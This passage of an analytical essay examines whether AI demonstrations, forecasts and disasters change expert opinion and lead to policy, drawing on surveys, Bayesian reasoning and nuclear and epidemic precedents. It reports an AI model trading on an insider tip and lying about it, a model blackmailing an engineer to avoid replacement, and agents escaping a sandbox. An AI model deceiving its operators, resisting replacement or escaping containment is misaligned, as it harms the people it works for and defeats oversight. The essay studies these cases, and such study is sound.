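| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
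| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, though the FrontierMath question was much easier for those who answered late, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Their worst error was underestimating revenue, partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was already out of date. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters assumed would have given only $19.2 billion.

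*AI 2027* erred in the same directions. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. In 2026, someone who had worked on grading the scenario's predictions wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

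Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which may differ from how much more they produce with it. The evidence on productivity was more mixed. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI had doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project concluded that AI was speeding up research less than the group had assumed in its scenario, mainly because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI had helped at the start.

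In 2026, forecasters continued to underpredict test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April. The institute asked what the best time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The best figure then was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

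Superforecasters also misjudged how soon AI would rival them at forecasting. In February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). That July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that AI had probably drawn level. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human score dates from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The company has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is a good one, since the models have kept improving while the human score has stayed fixed.

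The rule about benchmarks and the economy is only partly right. Broad panels of experts underestimated progress on benchmarks. People who already believed in fast progress were about right or slightly too high on benchmarks, but even they underestimated revenue. The clearest overestimates were about things that require many other people to change, such as propaganda, driverless transport and public concern. Some AI Digest forecasters expected job losses and safety fears to make attention to AI surge in 2025, but attention hardly changed. This is some evidence against Sutskever's prediction that visible progress will make the public want something done.

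Forecasters also underestimated at least one danger. In 2025, OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. The AI Digest group had given this only a 30% chance. Many argued that models would not invent truly new threats, but a model could meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by giving real help to someone with only basic training.

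### When a machine passes the test

When a machine passes a test of intelligence, people often decide that the test never required intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess was once a symbol of human thought, but it looked more like arithmetic after Deep Blue won by searching up to 200 million positions a second. Someone who discounts every achievement this way can watch many demonstrations without ever changing their forecast.

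But sometimes the test really was too easy. Karnofsky gives the example of Winograd schemas, short questions about ambiguous sentences. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too big, and the machine has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The researchers who proposed the test thought that tricks with word order would not work and that a machine would have to understand the situation. In a 2016 contest, the best programs barely beat chance. By 2019, AI had reached 90%, about the human level, but critics suspected that it was exploiting accidental patterns in the questions.

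Researchers then built WinoGrande, a larger set of questions, and removed those that simple pattern-matching could solve. People scored 94% on it, and the best systems scored between 59% and 74%. Three years later, a language model scored 96.1%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted this test too, because crowdworkers had written the sentences in bulk and the filter may have missed some easy ones.

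Other benchmarks have similar problems. AI beat the human score on a famous image-recognition test in 2015, but the photographs were well lit and had an obvious subject, and the human score came from just two people. Test designers also tend to choose problems that are slightly too hard for current systems, which partly explains the fast progress. Sceptics are right that benchmarks measure less than they seem to. Karnofsky accepted most of this, but thought that anyone who used the chatbots of 2025 could see that the chatbots understood such sentences.

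One way to tell a fair objection from an excuse is to check whether the sceptic named the harder test in advance. In early 2023 an economics professor bet that no AI would reliably get an A on his exams before 2029. Three months later GPT-4 got an A, and he conceded. A technology entrepreneur offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a general-purpose language model to do a reasoning task he had designed, and someone claimed the money two days later. Karnofsky chose these cases because the sceptics lost, so they don't show how often that happens. But unlike most people on either side, both men made claims that an AI's performance could disprove.

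### Whether forecasters wait for the release

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its surveys are the best evidence that experts learn a lot from new releases about what is coming, which they would not if they could fully imagine future systems. It asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061. In the summer of 2022, the date was 2060. By the October 2023 survey, after the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, it was 2047.

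The estimate barely moved in six years, although the respondents had access to the research that led to ChatGPT. It then moved 13 years in little more than one year. Some of that change could reflect a different mix of respondents, since AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences in 2023. The dates are also unreliable because they depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, almost 70 years later, even though a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. But the wording stayed the same between surveys, so the change is more informative than either date.

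A forecast can change a lot without having been a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks the next model has a 50% chance of being impressive. They will put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 60% if it is and 20% if it isn't. Their probability today should be 40%, the average of the two. They will have to revise it after the release, but they can't know in advance whether it will go up or down. If forecasters keep revising in the same direction after each release, they were probably giving too little weight to evidence they already had.

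More recent revisions have been smaller. FRI asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where technologies like electricity score 8 and those like agriculture score 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their timelines had become slightly shorter.

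## What a demonstration can change in an observer's mind

Forecasters who change their dates after a release are treating the release as evidence. How far they ought to move depends on what they expected to see. The rule for this, Bayes' theorem, is easiest to state in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives that a danger is real before seeing a result, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the danger is real, divided by its probability if it isn't.

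Two people can watch the same demonstration, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and reach different conclusions. Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that future AI systems will seriously deceive the people who run them. They both watch a model lie during a test. Ana thinks this result is 20 times more likely if the danger is real, so her odds become 20 to 19, or about 51%. Ben expected the model to lie in a test like that whether or not the danger is real, so he stays at 5%.

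Anyone who would be alarmed by a demonstration should be at least slightly reassured if the test doesn't produce one. Suppose Ana thought the model had an 80% chance of lying if the danger is real and a 4% chance if it isn't. If the model had told the truth, her probability that the danger is real should have fallen from 5% to about 1%.

An observer's starting point also matters. Someone who starts at 0.1% and agrees with Ana about the ratio ends at only about 2%. That person can seem stubborn to Ana even though they both give the evidence the same weight.

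### Experts who find the result obvious

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described people like Ben in December 2024. He wrote that when knowledgeable optimists see an AI system do something that looks bad, they can examine the code and the training data and reply that of course it did that. Algorithms follow their source code, so someone who understood them well enough would never be surprised. People who failed to predict the behaviour will often feel afterwards that it was obvious. Either way, the optimists see no reason to worry more.

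Byrnes thinks the risk of extinction from AI is large, and he answered that the demonstration is aimed at other people. Some optimists are wrong about how algorithms behave, and they may learn something from it. Others understand algorithms well but are too hopeful about how people or institutions will behave, so they can predict the result correctly and still be wrong about the danger. He suggested presenting a demonstration alongside real quotations from people whose claims it disproves.

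This seems right, but it is a large concession. Companies and governments rely on technical experts to tell them what a result means, and those experts are the people most likely to say that they expected it. Asking them for a prediction beforehand would at least show whether they really did. One sceptic who replied to Byrnes more or less volunteered a prediction. He would change his mind if a model trained to predict text turned into an agent that relentlessly maximised some goal, which he thought had practically no chance of happening. But he would learn nothing from another case in which researchers gave an AI a goal and it pursued it.

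Another reader separated three doubts that sceptics may have:

- **Capability.** Very powerful AI is centuries away.
- **Motives.** A truly intelligent system would realise that it ought to be kind.
- **Control.** People will keep hold of AI however clever it becomes.

A capability demonstration can address only doubts about capability, and this reader thought that ChatGPT had changed the minds of many people who had them. Examples of bad behaviour address doubts about motives, though a sceptic can always answer that the model wasn't yet clever enough to know better. The reader saw no way to demonstrate a takeover. Byrnes similarly argued that only real deaths would disprove the belief that nobody would be stupid enough to run a lethal AI, or that a manager or a government would stop anyone who tried.

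That may be too pessimistic, because events well short of a takeover are some evidence about control. When OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July 2026, anyone who had assumed that a leading developer could keep a system inside a test had reason to reconsider. The escape is much weaker evidence about whether people could regain control of a far more capable system.

Some readers thought demonstrations fail because they are weak. One imagined explaining the chemistry of gunpowder to someone from the past, who follows every step but still laughs at the idea that a small piece of metal could hurt them from across a field. Shooting an apple out of their hand would convince them. The example illustrates Sutskever's point well, but a gun does the same thing every time, and the viewer doubts only that it works. Most of the dispute about AI is about how systems nobody has built would behave.

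### What forecasters said would change their minds

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI in April and May 2023. They asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median initial estimate was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the worried experts.

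The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030. The table gives each group's median estimate if the event happened.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics (0.1% at the start) | Worried group (25% at the start) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents | 1.3% | 17% |
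| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1% | 25% |
| AI autonomously and intentionally sways a democratic election | 1% or 1.5% (the study gives both) | 20% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend | 0.1% | 2% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 0.1% | 6% |
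| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.2% | 40% |

The finding about self-copying AI would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold. By the updating rule, that implies a likelihood ratio of about 10, so the sceptics would treat the finding as strong evidence. Their median estimate would still be only 1% because it started so low. The median sceptic also gave the finding only a 1% chance of occurring. But a small probability can be enough to justify preparation. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the right policy would be the same at 1% as at 25%.

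The median worried participant would not change their view. Some thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Others thought it would be mildly good news, since it would show that evaluators were catching such behaviour in time. Because a demonstration of danger also shows that someone is looking for it, its alarming and reassuring effects can cancel out.

This question was still the best one for bringing the sides together, mostly because of what would happen if evaluators found nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrated this with a sceptic they called Blake (0.2%) and a worried participant they called Yael (22.9%). If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% while Blake barely moved, and the two would disagree more. If evaluators hadn't found them by the end of 2030, Yael would fall to 19.4%. Weighing both possibilities, the researchers expected the gap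 between Blake and Yael to shrink by only about 5%.

Many events that people discuss as milestones would have made little difference. The median member of each group would have found it completely uninformative if AI wrote several published review articles and five of the most popular phone apps, or if the American economy grew by at least 4% a year. The same was true of at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models seeking things like resources or their own survival as a means to other goals. One participant said this was not very difficult to demonstrate, and another had already reviewed a paper that claimed it. As with Ben, published examples of worrying behaviour may have little effect on informed people because they already expect more of them.

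After accounting for how likely each answer was, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the worried group. The sceptics would not have changed their views if alignment researchers changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the most likely reason for this pattern was that people assume a trusted colleague who changes their mind must have seen something new. If so, a demonstration might persuade most people indirectly, by first persuading someone they trust.

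Discussion alone changed little. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. At the end, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion also hardly moved either side in the institute's larger 2022 tournament.

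Scholars who do joint research with their opponents seem somewhat more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Several said their joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. This suggests that new evidence helps change minds, though these scholars were describing their own changes of mind and mostly kept their original theories.

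The worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of the six said that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. So a more capable system made some experts less worried, because they thought other people had noticed the risk. If those people assume in turn that the experts have the risk under control, both groups could become less worried at the same time.

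I would not put much weight on the exact figures in the table, and the study contains a good reason for caution.

For the question about deadly incidents, participants first made a ten-minute forecast and later spent about an hour on a fuller one. The worried group's estimate if the incidents happened was 37% in the quick forecast and 17% in the slower one, so the incidents' expected effect on their estimate reversed direction. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.32% to 1.3%. The study had only 22 participants, all predicting how they would react to events they had not lived through, which people do badly.

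### Displays for officials

On 1 November 2023, officials at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park showed a model breaking the law and lying about it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had built the demonstration with GPT-4. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* describes how the model acted as a trader for a fictional investment firm. Its supposed colleagues told it that the firm was struggling, gave it a secret tip about a merger, and said that trading on such a tip was illegal. The model acknowledged this. After another message about the firm's troubles, it made the trade anyway, and when asked, it denied having used the tip.

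Apollo Research had made up the firm, the pressure and the tip, and the trades involved no real money. But nobody had told the model to trade illegally or to lie, and it did so consistently when Apollo repeated the test. *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists leaders from government, civil society and AI companies among the audience. It does not report measuring what they thought before or after the presentation.

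Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC that the behaviour was "more of an accident" than a plot. He found it a little reassuring that his team had needed to look for such a scenario. Fortune (2023) reported that the study showed how quickly people could use the technology for illegal activity. Its readers could easily have come away more alarmed than Hobbhahn was.

He also thought the result was "not a huge update" for OpenAI, which made the model. An official who had never imagined a chatbot lying about a crime might reasonably have learned a great deal from the same demonstration. This fits Byrnes's reply, since the people who learned least were probably those who already knew the model best.

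A striking demonstration is weaker evidence if the team tried many scenarios to find it. Suppose a worrying model would deceive people in 10% of possible scenarios, and a fairly harmless model in 2%. If the team picks one scenario at random and the model deceives someone, the likelihood ratio is 5, and an observer who saw a 5% chance that the model was the worrying kind should raise it to about 21%. Now suppose the team tries 100 unrelated scenarios and shows only the most striking result. It would almost certainly find deception in the worrying model, but it would also have an 87% chance of finding it in the harmless one. The ratio falls to about 1.15, and the observer should end up just under 6%. The audience would see the same display in both cases, so demonstrators should publish how many scenarios they tried. Apollo's repeated tests measure only how reliably the model misbehaves in the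 scenario Apollo found.

In 2025 Anthropic published a test with a similar design. Its Claude Opus 4 model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic had deliberately left it little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, so a sceptic could object that the script all but forced the result. This is a strong objection to using the test to estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, but a weaker one to using it as evidence that training had not reliably ruled blackmail out.

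People who demonstrate AI may also choose what to show based on what officials will respond to. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about work at the think tank RAND, Wei (2025) advised researchers to ask whether showing a particular ability would lead policymakers to pay attention and act. The ability should connect to something officials already care about and to a tool they already have, such as export controls, even if it isn't the most worrying ability on its own. Wei also wanted researchers to explain what a score means for a concrete risk, because an official may have only a minute to read about it.

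This advice is sensible for anyone who wants a result to be useful, but it could leave officials with a distorted picture, in which the dangers they see most often are the ones that fit existing laws. Realistic tests also take more resources. Wei described a progression from multiple-choice questions, through long tasks, to trials that measure how much AI helps people do something harmful. The early tests in this progression take the fewest resources but are the easiest for a sceptic to dismiss. Wei offered all this as advice and did not measure whether officials who saw such results acted differently.

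### Demonstrations that exaggerate

A demonstration can also persuade people of something false. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a supposed chess-playing machine in Vienna, with a human player hidden inside. It impressed audiences for decades. The trick worked because spectators took good chess as evidence that the machine could play, when a hidden person could produce the same moves.

Companies can easily mislead people with an edited demonstration. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat in real time about drawings and objects that a person was showing it. Google later acknowledged that its staff had given the model still images and typed prompts. The company had also shortened the delays before the model's responses. The model did produce the answers, but the demonstration didn't establish that it could follow live video and hold a spoken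 conversation about it.

Displays of danger can exaggerate too. In 2023 someone instructed an AI agent named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It made no progress, and a person had supplied its stated aims, so they were not evidence of the aims AI systems have in general. One of Byrnes's readers expected such displays to leave some sceptics unconvinced, and also disliked them because safety tests and demonstrations can themselves cause disasters, as the stress test at Chernobyl did. Displays like ChaosGPT may also make people who feel fooled slower to believe the next demonstration.

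This is a fair reason to want evidence before taking an alarm seriously. Another reader argued that if people could gain political power by warning of dangers they can't demonstrate, they would soon invent some, and nothing would favour the true warnings over the false ones. Byrnes answered that people should check the arguments themselves, and that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had good reasons to worry about AI long before anyone could demonstrate anything. Both points seem partly right. Most voters and officials can't check a technical argument, but they often can't tell an honest demonstration from a misleading one either, so they need someone independent to inspect it.

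### Attention, attitudes and lasting change

A story can get a politician's attention without a demonstration. In late 2021, before ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators about AI. They randomly varied what each legislator received. Some got a story, such as one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group got only basic information about the think tank. The researchers then counted how many legislators clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

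Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the comparison group, and expert information raised engagement about as much. There was no clear difference between emails about economic competition and emails about social and ethical harm. Legislators from states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond, which is encouraging if the aim is to reach people who know little about it. But legislatures with more staff and money engaged much more, so the legislators with the least access to information may also be the hardest to reach.

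The experiment is limited evidence against the idea that only a demonstration can influence people. Schiff and Schiff did not show anyone an AI system, and a click doesn't show that someone changed their beliefs or would vote differently. A working demonstration might have had much more effect than either kind of email.

It is also unclear how a demonstration would affect support for regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 national survey of Americans. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some of it, while people who trusted AI systems and the companies behind them were less likely to. Someone who spends a week with a helpful assistant could plausibly come to see AI as more powerful and also trust it more. If both happened, support for regulation might rise,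 fall or stay the same. The survey can't settle this because it compared different people at one time, not the same people before and after they used AI.

There is little evidence that a demonstration changes attitudes for long. Forecasts in the conference surveys shifted by 13 years around the release of ChatGPT, which is suggestive, but the surveys did not isolate the effect of using it. A better test would randomly assign people to use a capable system, watch a recording of it or read a description, and ask for their views beforehand, the next day and six months later. It would also offer them a choice that costs them money, such as donating part of their payment to safety research. The six-month answers would be the most useful, since Sutskever thinks people get used to things pretty fast.

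## How a visible event becomes policy

Even if a demonstration changes many people's minds, governments still have to act on it. The event first has to get the public's attention. Officials then have to put the problem on their agenda, the short list of problems they are seriously working on. They have to agree on a measure, and then somebody has to pay for it and enforce it. The process can break down at any of these steps. Most of what political scientists know about them comes from studying disasters such as hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

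### Getting attention and losing it

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the public agenda. Thomas Birkland, who has studied such events since the 1990s, added the condition that officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. Officials and industry experts often know about a problem long before anyone else and can keep it quiet. They can't keep an oil spill quiet, so environmental groups get a rare chance to set the terms of the debate.

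In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, measuring attention by news coverage and testimony to Congress. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, he found that greater damage and more news coverage generally went with more attention to the underlying problem. But the politics that followed differed a lot between types of disaster. An organised community of scientists and engineers wanted safer buildings and used each earthquake to ask for them. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief.

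AI has a community of researchers and institutes with their own proposals, so a serious accident would probably lead to more than a debate about compensation. But like oil and nuclear power, AI also has a rich industry that would take part.

An event can also draw attention away from another danger. Birkland later argued that focusing on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had eroded the government's ability to manage natural disasters, as Hurricane Katrina revealed in 2005. Consistent with his account, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, reported that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters, excluding grants to firefighters, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election.

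Attention also fades by itself. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in a problem follows a cycle that has little to do with how bad the problem is. The cycle has five stages:

1. The problem exists and worries some experts, but the public hardly notices.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
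4. They become discouraged or bored.
5. Another issue takes over, although the agencies and programmes set up in the meantime usually survive.

Downs was writing about the environment soon after the first Earth Day, as Gupta (2015) notes, and environmental concern has lasted much longer than his theory might suggest. But the timing he described has some support. Peters and Hogwood (1985) compared public opinion with changes in the organisation of the American government, and found that the government reorganised itself most actively when public concern about an issue was at its peak or just afterwards. A new agency can outlast the public concern that led to it, but its supporters may have only a short time to get it approved.

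### Having something ready to pass

John Kingdon explained why attention so often leads to nothing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three "streams" that mostly develop separately:

- **Problems.** Statistics, disasters and complaints persuade officials that something is wrong.
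- **Policies.** Specialists work out proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them.
- **Politics.** Elections, interest groups and the public mood determine what officials are willing to support.

A policy window is a period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. The release of ChatGPT opened one for AI. Windows close quickly, so a proposal also needs a policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for someone ready to push it as soon as a window opens.

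Congress, for example, had failed for about 15 years to agree on a general law about liability for oil spills. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and Congress passed the law in August 1990. The spill made the law much harder to oppose, though specialists didn't learn much from it about what such a law should contain.

An event far away can have the same effect. In January 2005 experts called the risk of flooding in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but the state took no large-scale action until Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect. This is one of the better examples for Sutskever's view, because people had heard a clear warning but agreed to pay only after seeing a similar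 disaster elsewhere.

Kingdon's theory also implies that governments will tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready, even if it doesn't fit the event very well. The theory is hard to disprove, because when an event leads to nothing, a researcher can usually find a missing stream.

### After the measure passes

The levees around New Orleans show that a government can respond to a disaster and still not be ready for the next one. After Hurricane Betsy struck the city in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on flood protection. It planned to finish by 1978, then by 1991, and then by 2008, but the work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

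Public pressure had faded again within a few years of Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the two most important rebuilding tasks. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their main concern. The survey questions differed, and some people may have stopped worrying because the repairs were going well. But flood protection needs money and inspections for decades, and few voters will still be asking for them.

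### Why elected governments underprepare

Healy and Malhotra tested whether American voters reward the president's party for preparing for disasters. They used data from nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up the damage from disasters and two kinds of federal spending in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and emergency planning. They then estimated this equation:

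vote share = county effect + year effect + b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × preparedness + b₄ × previous vote share + error

Vote share is the percentage of the county's voters who chose the president's party. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national swings. So b₂ and b₃ show whether the party did better than usual where it had spent more than usual. Both kinds of spending enter the equation as ln(dollars per person + 1), so an increase from $1 to $10 counts for much more than one from $101 to $110.

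In the fuller of their main models, the coefficient on relief spending, b₂, was 0.454. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points (0.454 × ln(11/2)), and each extra vote took about $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on the vote was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The government's budget is consistent with these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

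Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage a dollar of preparedness spending prevents. They found that spending 1% more over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million, which is roughly $7 for each dollar spent. Including the damage prevented in later years, they put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, assuming that the work loses 6% of its value each year and discounting future savings by 4% a year.

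This widely repeated figure is quite uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single cycle. The figure is also an average over past projects, so if the government chose the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would save less.

The finding about voters also has a weakness, because it may mainly show that they reward governments for sending them money. When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from collective relief, such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes. Just 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little for a good comparison with relief payments.

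Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, disputed the idea that voters don't want prevention. They surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief. Most also wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant, for example, higher taxes. To check whether people act on these views, Gilens and colleagues looked at ballot measures and found that those on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others.

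Both studies could be right. Relief arrives while a disaster is in the news, but a flood that was prevented gets no coverage, so voters may not know whom to thank. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If so, politicians neglect something the public would like because they expect no credit for it. Another study, reported in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), suggests that people oppose such spending because they lack information or have misconceptions, rather than because they have never been through a disaster. That counts against the idea that people must experience a danger before they will pay to prevent it.

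Voters may reward governments that make preparation visible. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in vote share was 1.9% more favourable to the president's party in those counties than elsewhere, though the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle. The programme reportedly helped to limit the damage.

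### Three nuclear accidents

Accidents at nuclear power plants are useful to compare because the technology and the main international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), stayed largely the same while the results differed.

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier and probably added to their fear.

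The Three Mile Island accident greatly changed the American nuclear industry. After a presidential commission reported, the regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance, so that the managers of a bad plant have to answer to their peers. Other countries sent observers and improved their own training. The IAEA began offering safety reviews to governments that asked for them, but nobody negotiated a treaty.

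Chernobyl led to two treaties within about five months. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, countries had drafted and adopted two conventions through the IAEA, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping a country that has had one. Nuclear operators later formed a world association, using the American institute created after Three Mile Island as a ready model.

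Those treaties are the standard example of a warning shot that worked, but they dealt only with what governments do after an accident, like the disaster relief that American voters reward. Neither treaty required anyone to make a reactor safer.

In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Some individual countries reacted more strongly. Germany, which the accident had not harmed, decided within months to close all its reactors. It already had a plan to do so, which it had postponed the year before.

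### Three epidemics

The respiratory disease SARS spread between countries in 2003, and international cooperation contained it within about four months. Two years later, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations to give the WHO more authority and require countries to report more outbreaks. The regulations are legally binding, but the WHO has no real power to punish countries that ignore them. Members had asked for a revision in 1995, so this solution too was partly ready before the event.

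The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa showed that the new rules were not enough. Critics said the WHO had declared an international emergency far too late. Experts called for better preparation, but governments made no new binding agreement.

COVID-19 then caused between 15 and 35 million more deaths than expected in normal years. Scientists shared data and developed vaccines very quickly. Governments cooperated less well. They supported a scheme to distribute vaccines fairly around the world, but rich countries bought a disproportionate share for themselves.

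WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They amended the health regulations in 2024 and adopted the treaty in 2025, but the United States is not part of it, it has no direct enforcement, and disputes about sharing samples of dangerous germs were left for later. Governments have also done surprisingly little to increase protection in their own countries, for example by stockpiling masks, monitoring wastewater and cleaning indoor air.

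The pandemic was about as visible as an event can be. It led to a lot of emergency spending and some international law, but much less preparation for the next pandemic than its death toll seems to justify.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

Writers on AI governance have used these cases to propose five conditions that make a warning shot more likely to produce an international agreement. The conditions are that a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments have political reasons to cooperate, and a solution is ready. The table rates all six events on these conditions. The ratings are rough, especially for politics and solutions.

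| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Favourable politics | Ready solution | International result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only domestic | Voluntary reviews |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Revised regulations in two years |
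| Ebola | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No new binding agreement |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Weak treaty after more than three years |

An existing institution probably helped a great deal after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, and it might well have refused to attend a conference called by its Cold War rivals. But every event in the table had an institution, so this condition can't explain why the results differed. Unlike the other two nuclear accidents, Chernobyl caused harm across borders, but so did Ebola and COVID-19. Fukushima may also have produced no treaty simply because the most obvious gap had already been closed. Countries had no general duty to warn each other of an accident in 1986, but they did by 2011.

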